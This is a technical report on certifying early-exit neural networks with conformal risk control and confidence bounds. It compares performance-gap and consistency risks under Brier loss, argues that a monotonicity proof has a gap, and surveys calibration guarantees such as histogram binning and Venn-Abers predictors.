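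But two distributions can be equally far from the truth and still far from each other. Take the patients of whom 70% have the disease, and suppose the full model gives them a 0.85 probability of disease and the early exit gives 0.55. Both are off by 0.15, in opposite directions, so each has a squared distance of 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 from the truth and a Brier score of 0.465, and the performance gap risk is zero. The predicted labels also agree, but the confidence scores differ by 0.30. A clinic that refers every case with a confidence below 0.60 to a specialist would refer all of these patients with the early exit and none with the full model.

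The same cancellation can happen with labels. If the early exit and the full model disagree on 20 of 100 inputs, and each is right on 10 of those, they make the same number of mistakes, so the gap in 0-1 loss is zero.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use the same kind of difference outside early exiting in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They study safety judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. After fine-tuning a judge, they compress the parameters added by fine-tuning. They then subtract the original judge's loss from the compressed judge's loss, both measured against true labels, and call the result functional distortion. By the algebra above, a functional distortion of zero under the Brier loss does not show that the two judges assign the same probabilities.

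Lamb and colleagues also prove upper bounds on a judge's own 0-1 risk and Brier risk, without subtracting a full model's risk. A low bound shows that the judge is good, whereas performance gap risk can be low even when the early exit is poor, as long as it is not much worse than the full model.

Averaging can hide a serious error even within a single image. For networks that classify every pixel of a street scene, Jazbec and colleagues average the Brier loss over the pixels. The Cityscapes images they use have 2048 × 1024 pixels, or about 2.1 million, and a distant child might cover 2,000 of them. If the early exit had the worst possible loss on all of those pixels and the full model had none, those pixels would add only 0.002 to the image's average loss.

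### Consistency risk

True labels can be expensive, especially if a specialist has to examine every image. The consistency risk replaces them with labels from the full model, so an engineer needs only unlabelled inputs. For the 0-1 loss, the replacement is the full model's predicted label. The full model's loss is then zero, and the risk is the share of inputs for which the early label differs from the full model's. In the example with 20 disagreements in 100 inputs, the performance gap risk is zero but the consistency risk is 0.20.

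For the Brier loss, Jazbec and colleagues draw the substitute label at random from the full model's predictive distribution. For the lesion in the first section, the full model gave probabilities of 0.60 for mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.05 for keratosis, so the draw produces "melanoma" 35% of the time. Always using the most probable label would reward overconfidence. The first exit gave the same lesion 0.93 for mole, 0.03 for melanoma and 0.04 for keratosis. If the label were always "mole", the first exit's Brier loss would be 0.007 and the full model's 0.285, so the first exit's inflated confidence would count as an improvement.

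With random labels, the result has a simple form, again worked here from the definitions. The full model's probabilities now play the part of the true ones, so one can put f in place of q in the formula for the performance gap. The full model's distance from itself is zero, which leaves

Brier consistency risk = average of Σₖ (eₖ − fₖ)²

This is the mean squared distance between the two distributions. The lesion confirms it:

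| Label drawn | Probability | Early loss minus full-model loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.60 | −0.278 |
| Melanoma | 0.35 | 1.022 |
| Keratosis | 0.05 | 0.402 |

The weighted average and the squared distance, 0.33² + 0.32² + 0.01², are both 0.211. An engineer could therefore skip the draw and compute the distance directly. This leaves the expected value unchanged, but the estimate no longer varies with the draw, and no input's loss can be negative.

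The same reasoning applies to any strictly proper score and gives a corresponding measure of difference, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the score's divergence. For the log loss, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory. That connection somewhat weakens the complaint that the log loss is hard to interpret, though a squared difference in probability is still easier to explain to a doctor.

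The formula also turns a risk level into a limit on changes in confidence. The squared change in the confidence score (the largest probability) can't exceed the squared distance between the distributions, even if the most likely class changes. If the Brier consistency risk is at most 0.05, the root-mean-square change in the confidence score is therefore at most √0.05, or about 0.22.

The limit is tighter when there are few classes, because any probability one class gains must come from the others. With two classes, a change of d in one probability changes the other by −d, so the squared distance is 2d² and the root-mean-square change is at most √0.025, or about 0.16. The limit is about 0.18 with three classes and about 0.22 with the thousand classes of ImageNet.

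These are loose limits for a safety-critical system. With two classes, a risk of 0.05 allows one input in ten to have a change of 0.50, provided that the other nine do not change. It also allows small changes on every input. If the full model gave every patient an 8% probability of cancer and the early exit gave 4%, the risk would be only 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032, but every patient would move from above the doctor's 6% threshold to below it.

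### Agreement with the full model or closeness to the truth

The two risks are equal if the full model's probabilities are true, but can differ widely otherwise. The table, calculated for this report, gives both risks for a group of patients, 70% of whom have the disease. Every probability in the table is above one half, so the gap in 0-1 loss is zero in all four rows.

| Full model | Early exit | Performance gap risk | Consistency risk |
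|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the early exit is exactly right and the full model is overconfident. Controlling the consistency risk would make the network less likely to stop there, although stopping would save computation and give a better probability. In the last row, the full model overstates the risk and the early exit overstates it more. The consistency risk of 0.02 would satisfy a level of 0.05, but the performance gap risk would not. So an engineer can't use the consistency risk as a conservative substitute for the performance gap risk when labels are missing.

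Controlling the consistency risk keeps the faster network's probabilities close to the full model's. That is the right aim for a hospital that has already tested the full model on its own patients, chosen an intervention threshold for that model's probabilities and trained its staff to use them. The hospital wants the faster network to reproduce even the full model's bias where the threshold already allows for it.

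Controlling the performance gap risk protects predictive quality, measured as closeness to the true probabilities, and requires true labels. It suits a user who will act directly on the predicted probabilities, as when calculating expected harm for ovarian tumours, and who can accept that individual probabilities may differ considerably from the full model's.

Neither Brier risk closely matches a decision that depends on one fixed threshold. A hospital could instead define a loss that is 1 when the early exit and the full model give probabilities on opposite sides of 6%, and 0 otherwise. Like the 0-1 loss, this loss ignores most of the distribution, but it would count every patient whose probability fell from 8% to 4%.

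## How a threshold is chosen and what is proved about it

After choosing a loss, an engineer needs a rule for setting the exit threshold from calibration data. Each rule below starts from a list of candidate thresholds, for example 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. An input's gap is the early answer's loss minus the full model's loss, and the measured gap is the average gap over the calibration set.

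At a threshold of 1, the network is meant to run to its last layer, so the gap is zero. Jazbec and colleagues use this setting when no lower threshold qualifies. Their definition lets the network stop when the confidence score equals the threshold, so a score rounded to exactly 1 would cause an early exit. An implementation therefore needs a separate "never exit" setting to rule this out.

### The naive rule

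The naive rule picks the lowest threshold whose measured gap is within the level, with no safety margin.

Suppose that the full model is always right, that the early answers at some threshold are wrong 6% of the time, and that the level is 5%. With 100 calibration examples, the naive rule accepts this threshold if five or fewer of the early answers are wrong, which happens for 44% of calibration sets. Having many candidates makes this worse, because the rule selects the lowest threshold that passes and some candidates pass by luck.

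### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct the naive rule with one pessimistic assumption. They add an imaginary example to the calibration set and give it the worst possible loss, B. The engineer then picks the lowest threshold for which

(n × measured gap + B) / (n + 1) ≤ level

where n is the number of real examples. The method generalises conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels and limits how often the true label is missing from it.

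B is 2 for the Brier loss, whose gaps lie between −2 and 2, and 1 for the 0-1 loss. Rearranging the formula shows that the rule accepts measured gaps up to ((n + 1) × level − B) / n.

| Calibration examples | Level | Largest accepted gap, Brier loss | Largest accepted gap, 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0305 | 0.0405 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0481 | 0.0491 |
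| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0090 |

With 100 calibration examples and a level of 0.01, the measured Brier gap must be below zero, so the network may exit early only if its early answers have a lower Brier score than the full model's on the calibration set. The limit on the gap reaches zero at 199 examples.

Jazbec and colleagues write that the naive threshold and this one already coincide at about 100 examples. That can happen when no candidate's measured gap falls between the two limits, but at a level of 0.05 the limits are 0.05 and 0.0305, so it cannot be relied on.

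The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues is short. Imagine adding the new input, with its true label, to the calibration set. Call the lowest threshold at which the average loss of all n + 1 examples is within the level the ideal threshold. Nobody can compute it, because the new label is unknown, but it is useful in the argument:

1. The chosen threshold is at least as high as the ideal one, because the rule assumed the worst possible loss for the new input.
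2. Suppose that no example's loss ever rises when the threshold rises. Then the new input's loss at the chosen threshold is no greater than its loss at the ideal one.
3. The ideal threshold depends on the n + 1 examples as a group and not on which of them is new. The new input is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is the group's average, which is within the level.

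This controls the risk in expectation, meaning on average over all possible calibration sets. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used photographs that each show several kinds of object, and defined the loss as the share of those kinds that the model missed. They set a target risk of 10% and used 4,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the risk on the remaining images averaged 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. If the results were spread evenly around their average, nearly half of the splits had a measured risk above 10%, though part of the spread comes from the limited number of test images. A hospital has only one calibration set, and it can't tell from control in expectation whether that set leads to a risk above the target.

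### Upper confidence bounds

Control with high probability addresses that worry. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold. This bound is at least as high as the true risk for all but a small share of calibration sets, which the examples below set at 10%. The method picks the lowest threshold for which the bound is below the level there and at every higher threshold.

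The simplest bound comes from an inequality of Hoeffding's. It adds a margin to the measured risk:

margin = (range of the loss) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ, the tolerated share of failures, is 0.1. With 100 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.107. Brier gaps span a range of 4, so their margin is 0.43, far too large for a level of 0.05. Reducing their margin to 0.05 takes about 7,400 examples.

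Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the losses vary as much as their range allows, but most gaps are probably close to zero because many early answers resemble the full model's. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which adapts to the variation in the data.

The Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound works like a series of bets. Take a hypothetical value r for the risk and start with a capital of 1. For each calibration example in turn, multiply the capital by

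1 − s(L − r)

where L is the example's loss and s is the stake. The capital grows when the loss is lower than r and shrinks when it is higher. If r is the true risk, each bet is fair, and a fair game that starts with 1 has at most a 10% chance of ever exceeding 10. A capital above 10 is therefore good evidence that the true risk is lower than r. The bound is the lowest r at which the capital exceeds 10 at some point in the series.

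The stake for each example depends only on the examples before it. It is the smaller of a fixed cap and √(2 ln(1/δ) / nσ²), where σ² is a running estimate of the variance. Losses that vary little therefore lead to larger stakes and a tighter bound. In simulations, Bates and colleagues found this bound the tightest for losses that take many values. For losses of only 0 or 1, they recommend an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. A bound they tried based on the normal approximation sometimes held less often than it should, especially when the true risk was small.

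The stake is capped because the proof fails if the capital can become negative. With a Brier gap of 2 and r = 0, the multiplier is 1 − 2s, so the stake s must not exceed 1/2. Jazbec and colleagues, who extended the bound to negative losses, prove it for a cap of 1/4 and allow 1/2 if the true risk is not negative. Our own argument shows that this condition is unnecessary. The search for r starts at zero, so the reported bound is never negative and always holds when the true risk is negative.

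The default cap of 1 in Jazbec and colleagues' pseudocode, however, is too high for Brier gaps. At r = 0.05, a gap of 2 would multiply the capital by −0.95, and a second such gap would make it positive again. The gambler would then have lost only about 10% of the capital after two of the worst possible results, and the guarantee would no longer follow. Elsewhere in the paper, they specify a loss bound of 2 for Brier gaps, so a user needs to change the default.

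Even the better bound stays above zero when all 100 measured gaps are exactly zero. With a cap of 1/2, the capital exceeds 10 when (1 + r/2)¹⁰⁰ does, which gives a bound of about 0.047, barely below a level of 0.05. If the gaps were all equal but positive, they could be at most about 0.003 to meet that level, compared with 0.0305 for conformal risk control. With 1,000 gaps of zero, the bound falls to about 0.005.

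Bates and colleagues suggest collecting enough examples to bring the bound within 10% of the true risk. For losses between 0 and 1, they estimate that this takes about 1,000 examples for a risk of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. Smaller sets still give a valid guarantee but make the thresholds higher than necessary.

### Learn-then-Test and clipped losses

Learn-then-Test, a framework by some of the same researchers, chooses a threshold through a series of statistical tests. Each one tests the hypothesis that a candidate threshold's risk exceeds the allowed level. The engineer calculates a p-value, the probability of results at least as good as hers if the hypothesis were true, and accepts the threshold if the p-value is small enough.

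Testing many thresholds separately at the 10% level would give many chances of a false pass. The engineer can avoid this with fixed-sequence testing, which means setting the order of the tests in advance, starting with the safest threshold and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 10% level. The method doesn't assume that risk falls as the threshold rises, which may be why Schuster and colleagues chose Learn-then-Test for CALM, their early-exit language model.

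CALM obtains its p-values from the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which requires losses between 0 and 1, so Schuster and colleagues replace every negative gap with zero. Jazbec and colleagues object that this clipping discards the inputs on which the early answer was better.

In a hypothetical set of 100 calibration examples, suppose the early answer's Brier loss is 0.30 higher than the full model's on 20, 0.20 lower on 15 and the same on the rest. The measured gap is (6 − 3)/100 = 0.03, which conformal risk control accepts at a level of 0.05. With clipping, the 15 negative differences count as zero, so the measured gap is 0.06 and the rule rejects this threshold. The network then has to use a higher threshold, so it exits later and saves less computation.

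For the Brier loss, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound would require halving the clipped gaps. Jazbec and colleagues count this as another drawback, but it is harmless if the engineer also halves the level.

Learn-then-Test doesn't require clipping, though. Bates and colleagues point out that a confidence bound and a p-value give the same information, because the bound is below the level when the test rejects the hypothesis that the risk is at or above it. An engineer could therefore use the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound in Learn-then-Test and keep the negative gaps.

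### A gap in the proof of control in expectation

The proof of conformal risk control assumes that no example's loss rises when the threshold rises. Early-exit networks violate this assumption because, for some inputs, an early exit gives the right answer and a later one gives a wrong answer, which researchers call overthinking. Raising the threshold then replaces the right answer with the wrong one.

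In Proposition 1, Jazbec and colleagues try to avoid the problem by assuming only that the average loss over all inputs doesn't rise from one exit to the next, a property they call marginal monotonicity. From this they conclude that the average risk doesn't rise with the threshold, and they describe the relaxation as their main technical insight.

A check done for this report found a gap in the proof steps listed above. If the average risk is monotone, it is no higher at the chosen threshold than at the ideal one. But step 3 limits the new input's own loss at the ideal threshold, not the average risk there. The new input helped determine that threshold, and a low threshold is more likely to qualify when the new input's loss there is small. Its loss can therefore be lower than the average risk at the ideal threshold. The proof treats the two as equal in expectation, which is correct only for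 a threshold chosen without the new input.

The conclusion can fail too. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already published a counterexample showing that their rule requires monotone losses, and small changes turn it into an early-exit network. The network has ten early exits and a full model that is always right. Every exit gives all inputs the same confidence score, slightly higher than the previous exit's, so each candidate threshold sends all inputs to a single exit. Each early exit is wrong on 6% of inputs, independently of the others. The average loss is 6% at every early exit and 0 at the full model, so it never rises and the network meets the condition of Proposition 1.

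Now apply conformal risk control to the 0-1 loss with 100 examples and a level of 5%:

- The rule accepts a threshold if (errors + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05, meaning at most four errors.
- An exit that is wrong 6% of the time makes at most four errors in 100 with a probability of 0.277.
- The probability that at least one of the ten exits passes is 1 − 0.723¹⁰ = 0.961.
- Whichever exit passes, its risk on new inputs is still 6%. The expected loss is 0.961 × 6%, or about 5.8%, which is above the level.

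Having too many candidates causes the failure. The expected loss would be 1.7% with one early exit, 4.8% with five, and 5.1% with six, which exceeds the level. With 99 early exits, each wrong on 10% of inputs, the expected loss would be about 9.1%.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a general formula for the counterexample, which yields the same 5.8%. The paper discusses the counterexample as a problem for conformal risk control in general, and this report applies it to Proposition 1.

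Real networks are unlikely to behave this badly. Neighbouring thresholds usually send most inputs to the same exit, so their measured gaps rise and fall together, which leaves fewer independent chances for a threshold to pass by luck. In the experiments by Jazbec and colleagues, the average test risk stayed within the level. This is reassuring about those networks, but risk control is appealing because its guarantee is meant to hold for any network, and Proposition 1 doesn't establish that.

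### Repairs and their conditions

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple fix in their original paper. For each calibration example, they replace the loss at a given threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any higher one. The new losses never rise as the threshold rises, so the original proof applies to them. They are also never lower than the real losses, so the guarantee also holds for the real losses.

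For early-exit networks, this repair includes clipping, because the gap at the highest threshold is zero and so the replaced gap can't be negative. The repair also assigns each input the gap of its worst later exit, even if the network wouldn't use that exit at the chosen threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the repair is useful only when the losses are already nearly monotone.

Their appendix applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each example, which is less wasteful, but they prove only that the risk meets the level as the calibration set grows without limit. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use this version for language models that may decline to answer. They note that the finite-sample theorem can't be applied directly to their loss, because accepting a correct answer lowers it and accepting a wrong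 one raises it. With a target of 15% errors among accepted answers, they measured 14.3% on one set of questions and 13.8% on another.

Aldirawi and colleagues keep the original rule and calculate how far the expected loss can exceed the level. For m candidate thresholds and losses between 0 and B, the excess is at most

B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m)))

which is of the order of √(log m / n). The candidates must form a fixed, finite list, the examples must be independent and from the same source as the new inputs, and the highest threshold must have a risk within the level. The last condition is easy to meet here because the full model's gap is zero. An engineer who wants the original level can subtract the excess from it and run the rule with the lower one, provided that the highest threshold's risk is within that lower level.

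The network with ten early exits has 11 thresholds, for which the formula allows an excess of 0.144. The expected loss is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 19%, while its true value is 5.8%. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that no general bound for this rule can shrink faster, because the excess is of that order for some distributions. In their proof, however, the risk at the highest threshold equals the level, whereas in an early-exit network it is zero, so a better bound for early exiting may exist.

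The correction is larger for Brier gaps. They range from −2 to 2, so one has to add 2 to every gap and to the level, which gives losses between 0 and 4. This shift does not change the original rule, but B in the formula for the excess becomes 4. The table lists the published values for 100 thresholds, multiplied accordingly.

| Calibration examples | Excess for losses from 0 to 1 | Excess for Brier gaps |
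|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0563 | 0.225 |
| 10,000 | 0.0178 | 0.071 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.022 |

At a level of 0.05, the lowered level is positive only with more than about 20,300 examples. Clipping the gaps would halve their range and reduce this number to about 5,100. Clipping can therefore help when the correction depends on the range of the loss, even though it raises the measured gap.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead bases its guarantee on stability. Given n + 1 examples, a rule chooses a threshold from n of them and incurs a loss on the one left out. Averaging this loss over each choice of the omitted example gives the leave-one-out loss. The rule is β-stable if the expected difference between the leave-one-out loss and the average loss of a reference rule that sees all n + 1 examples is at most β. Angelopoulos proves that a β-stable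 rule keeps the expected loss within the level as long as the reference rule's expected loss is at most the level minus β.

When losses are monotone, conformal risk control has a β of zero, which recovers the original theorem. In the counterexample, a single example can determine whether an exit passes, and so can send every input to a different exit with unrelated errors.

For losses that aren't monotone, Angelopoulos proves a bound on the excess for the naive rule on a fixed grid, and this bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. It requires independent examples, losses between 0 and 1, and one threshold with zero loss on every input. For the network with ten early exits, the bound is 0.197, somewhat looser than that of Aldirawi and colleagues.

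Brier gaps don't satisfy these conditions as they stand, but they do once they are clipped and halved. Shifting and rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 would instead turn the full model's gap of zero into 0.5, so there would no longer be a threshold with zero loss.

Angelopoulos also proves a much smaller bound on the excess, proportional to 1/(n + 1), for losses that change smoothly with the threshold. This bound requires the measured risk to cross the level steeply and to stay away from it elsewhere. Early-exit losses are not smooth, because an input's loss jumps when the threshold passes one of its confidence scores and the input moves to another exit.

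### When a higher threshold raises the risk

Proposition 1 depends on Lemma 1, another claim by Jazbec and colleagues, which states that if the average loss over all inputs doesn't rise from one exit to the next, then the risk doesn't rise with the threshold. The objection to this lemma, again worked out in this report, is that changing the threshold affects only some inputs. Inputs whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds move to a later exit, and the others stay where they are. An average improvement over all inputs may not hold for the inputs that move.

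Here is an invented network with one early exit, applied to 100 inputs.

| Early exit's confidence score | Inputs | Early exit's errors | Full model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 13 |

The full model makes 13 errors on the 100 inputs and the early exit makes 25, so the network satisfies the assumption. At a threshold of 0.50, every input exits early and the gap is (25 − 13)/100 = 0.12. At 0.70, only the 70 inputs with higher scores exit early. The early exit makes 10 errors on them and the full model would make 8, so the gap is (10 − 8)/100 = 0.02.

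At a threshold of 0.90, the 30 inputs with a score of 0.75 also run through the full model, which makes five more errors on them than the early exit did. This raises the gap to 0.07. If the level is 0.05, the threshold of 0.70 is safe but 0.90 isn't, even though it seems more cautious.

The problem comes from the 40 inputs with a score of 0.95, because the early exit gets a fifth of them wrong. Early exits are often overconfident in this way, so the example is plausible, although the full model's poor results on the middle group may be less typical.

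Jazbec and colleagues support their assumption with measurements on ImageNet, where accuracy and Brier score generally improved from exit to exit in four networks. Those measurements cover all inputs at each exit, but Lemma 1 requires improvement on the inputs that change exits at each step. An engineer can check this more directly by plotting the measured gap against the threshold.

### A downward scan that needs no monotonicity

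Jazbec and colleagues also use Lemma 1 to prove control with high probability. This proof is easier to repair, because the upper-confidence-bound rule doesn't need monotone losses or a monotone risk. Bates and colleagues note that without monotonicity they would need a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. On a finite grid, the order of the tests makes such a bound unnecessary.

The procedure begins with the full model, which needs no test because its gap is zero. The engineer then moves down the grid one threshold at a time and computes the bound for each. She stops at the first threshold whose bound isn't below the level and uses the last one that passed.

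The scan moves down and stops at the first threshold that fails, so it can choose a threshold whose true risk exceeds the level only if the first such threshold passes. That threshold passes only if its bound is below the level, and therefore below its true risk. If the bound is valid, this happens for at most 10% of calibration sets. The true risks don't depend on the calibration set, so neither does which threshold is the first unsafe one. A bound that is valid for one threshold at a time is therefore enough.

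The argument does not assume that risk falls as the threshold rises. In the invented network above, the scan would most likely stop at 0.90, where the true gap is 0.07, and never reach the safe threshold of 0.70. The lack of monotonicity adds some computation but does not weaken the guarantee. A finer grid does not weaken it either, though the extra tests add chances to stop too soon. By contrast, the correction by Aldirawi and colleagues grows with the number of thresholds.

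The chosen threshold must itself pass. Bates and colleagues require this, but the formula in Jazbec and colleagues requires only that all higher thresholds pass. Taken literally on a finite grid, it selects the first threshold that fails. If every threshold down to 0.90 passes and 0.89 fails, the formula returns 0.89, however high the risk there. This may be an error only in the notation and not in their code. The bound must also be valid over the full range of the loss. For Brier gaps, that range is −2 to 2, which limits the stake in the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound to at most 1/2.

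This scan is the fixed-sequence testing procedure from Learn-then-Test. The argument for it is not new, but this report applies it to the rule of Jazbec and colleagues. They recommend upper confidence bounds over Learn-then-Test unless marginal monotonicity is known to fail, and they report larger savings with the bounds. But the two methods choose the same threshold when they use the same bound, losses and order of tests. The larger savings probably come from the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound and the unclipped gaps, and an engineer can use both without assuming monotonicity.

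The scan can also provide control in expectation. Suppose she runs it with a level of 0.03 and allows failure for only 1% of calibration sets. The risk is at most 0.03 in the other 99%, and the average Brier gap can't exceed 2 in the failures. The expected risk is therefore at most 0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.0497, which is within a level of 0.05. This would take about 310 examples even if every measured gap were zero, whereas conformal risk control would need only 39 in that case. The correction by Aldirawi and colleagues needs 20,300. The scan's guarantee also doesn't depend on Proposition 1 or Lemma 1.

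## What the guarantee leaves out

A valid threshold limits how much early exits add to the full model's average loss. A hospital may also need to know whether the full model performs well, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and whether the guarantee holds for small groups of patients and for next year's data. Methods exist for all of these problems, but each requires labelled data, computing time or some loss of detail.

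### Relative and absolute risk

Both risks that Jazbec and colleagues define compare the early answer with the full model's. Suppose that 70% of a group of patients have a disease and the full model gives each patient a 0.99 probability of having it. Its average Brier loss is 0.59, compared with 0.42 if it gave 0.70. If the first exit also gives 0.99, the performance gap risk and the consistency risk are both zero. Every threshold then passes, and the network stops early with inflated probabilities.

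Jazbec and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in street scenes from the video game GTA5. The network they adapted to these images performed much worse than it had on real streets, and its later exits were barely better than its first. Because the exits differed so little in labelling quality, the network could save a lot of computation even at a level of 0.01. Large savings at a strict level can therefore be a sign that the full model is weak.

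An engineer can instead control the absolute risk, which is the early answer's own Brier score. The downward scan from the previous section still works, but the full model now needs a test too, because its risk is no longer zero. If the full model fails, no threshold qualifies, and running every layer does not guarantee the chosen risk level either. The engineer then has to improve the model, collect more informative inputs, accept a higher risk level or leave the decision to people.

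Sometimes no model can attain a given level. The minimum for these identical-looking patients is 0.42, so 0.40 would be unattainable. More calibration data or more layers would not help, but a new blood test might.

A sensible absolute level also depends on how common the disease is. In the Mass General Brigham data, a model that gave every patient the average 2.9% risk of sepsis would have a Brier score of 0.056. In the ADNEX data, where nearly half of the women had cancer, the equivalent model would score 0.50. A level of 0.06 would therefore be trivial to meet for sepsis and extremely demanding for ovarian tumours. One remedy is to set the level as a fraction of the score that a model like this would get on the same data.

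Absolute control can also let early exiting increase the loss substantially. If the full model has a Brier score of 0.10 and an early exit has 0.18, a level of 0.20 permits the exit even though it nearly doubles the loss. Controlling the performance gap as well prevents this. Suppose the engineer shows that the full model's Brier score is at most 0.20 and the performance gap is at most 0.05, and that each bound fails for at most 5% of calibration sets. The early answers then have a Brier score of at most 0.25 for at least 90% of calibration sets.

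The methods described so far need held-out labels, but Lamb and colleagues bound the absolute Brier risk of language-model safety judges using only the judges' training examples. Their bound depends on a judge's loss on those examples and the number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit the examples well by chance.

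The usual method stores 64 bits of learned values and 512 bits of scaling factors for one judge, with one factor for each of 32 layers. Lamb and colleagues use a single factor for all the layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80. By their formula, this would lower the bound from about 0.21 to 0.14, given 10,000 examples, a measured Brier score of 0.10 (in the shorter form) and a 5% chance of failure. A Hoeffding bound from another 10,000 held-out examples would be tighter, at about 0.11, so their method is mainly useful when labels are scarce. It also assumes that the model being judged, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same after certification.

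### Probabilities that match frequencies

The Brier bound only partly certifies calibration, though Lamb and colleagues present it as a certificate of both calibration and accuracy. In the shorter form, the calibration term can't exceed the Brier score, but a score of 0.05 still allows a root-mean-square gap of 0.22 between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For rare events, miscalibration barely changes the Brier score. In the sepsis data, a model that gave every patient a 0% risk would score 0.058, almost the same as the calibrated constant forecast's 0.056.

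Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, asked when calibration can be guaranteed without assumptions about the source of the data. They studied methods that use a calibration set to correct the scores of a trained two-class model. They wanted a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the corrected score is within a margin ε of the true frequency of the positive class among inputs with the same score. They also wanted ε to shrink to zero as the calibration set grows.

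They proved that no method can achieve this if it always maps different scores to different probabilities. Such methods include temperature scaling, as well as Platt scaling and beta calibration, which fit other smooth curves to the scores. A network's scores can take so many values that two patients may never share one. One patient's outcome is almost no evidence of a frequency, and these methods never pool patients with different scores. If the guarantee must hold with 90% probability for every possible source, ε can't fall below 0.20, however large the calibration set.

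Temperature scaling greatly reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error, and this result doesn't mean that the method works badly. But a measured calibration error describes one kind of data, and turning it into a guarantee requires an assumption about how frequencies vary with the score.

Histogram binning avoids the problem by pooling patients. It divides the scores into intervals, called bins, and replaces every score in a bin with the observed frequency there. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − α, every bin's frequency is within this margin of the truth:

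margin = √(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

Here B is the number of bins, N is the number of calibration examples in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. The table gives the margin for ten bins and α = 0.1.

| Examples in the bin | Margin if 6% have the disease | Margin if 50% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

With 1,000 examples in a bin and an observed frequency of 6%, the true frequency could be from about 2% to 10%. That range is too wide for a doctor whose threshold is 6%. A margin of one percentage point requires about 10,000 examples in that bin, or 100,000 across ten equal bins. Fewer bins would need less data, but more patients with different risks would get the same probability, which lowers resolution.

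For an early-exit network, the engineer can fix the exit threshold first and then use fresh labelled examples to bin the probabilities that reach the user. The proof covers any fixed scoring model, including a network with a fixed threshold. Correcting the exits would change their confidence scores, so the engineer would have to choose the threshold again.

Venn-Abers predictors, developed by Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej, form the groups from the data. They use a curve of observed frequency that never falls as the score rises, like the one Dimitriadis and colleagues use to measure miscalibration. For each new patient, the method fits the curve twice, once as if she were healthy and once as if she had cancer, and reports both probabilities. Suppose she joins a flat part of the curve with 19 calibration patients, one of whom has cancer. If the rest of the curve stays the same, the two probabilities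 are 1/20 and 2/20, or 5% and 10%.

The probability that corresponds to her true outcome is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows which of the two that is. In this example they lie on opposite sides of the 6% threshold, which is a useful warning that there isn't enough data to make the decision. With 1,999 patients on the flat part, 100 of them with cancer, the probabilities would be 5.00% and 5.05%. The true frequency could still lie outside that narrow range, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets.

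Conformal predictive distributions do a similar job for numerical outcomes. Suppose a network estimates that a pedestrian is 30 metres away. If it overestimated the distance by more than 6 metres in 5 of 99 calibration examples, the method gives a probability of 5% to 6% that the pedestrian is closer than 24 metres. Over many inputs, outcomes fall below the stated 5% point about 5% of the time. The method needs ordered outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly to a list of diagnoses.

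All these methods struggle when labels are few. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, study one predictor used on many related questions, such as the same diagnosis at different hospitals, with a handful of labels for each. Each hospital has its own curve linking the model's score to the true frequency, and the curves are similar.

Li and Yang measure the excess Brier score over perfect recalibration, which is also an upper limit on the mean squared calibration error. Ignoring constant factors, they give an excess of about 0.16 when each of 300 questions is recalibrated with only its own 16 labels. Pooling all 4,800 labels estimates the shared shape to within about 0.0035. If a hospital's curve is simply higher or lower than the shared one, correcting for the difference adds about 1/16, or 0.06, to the excess, and ignoring it adds the square of the difference.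 By this rough calculation, adjusting the shared curve helps a hospital with 16 labels only if its own curve differs by more than about 0.25.

The theory assumes that a higher score never means a lower true frequency and that all hospitals have the same mix of scores. The second assumption is doubtful for a model like Epic's, whose scores differed greatly between health systems. The guarantee also covers only the average across hospitals, so one unusual hospital could do much worse.

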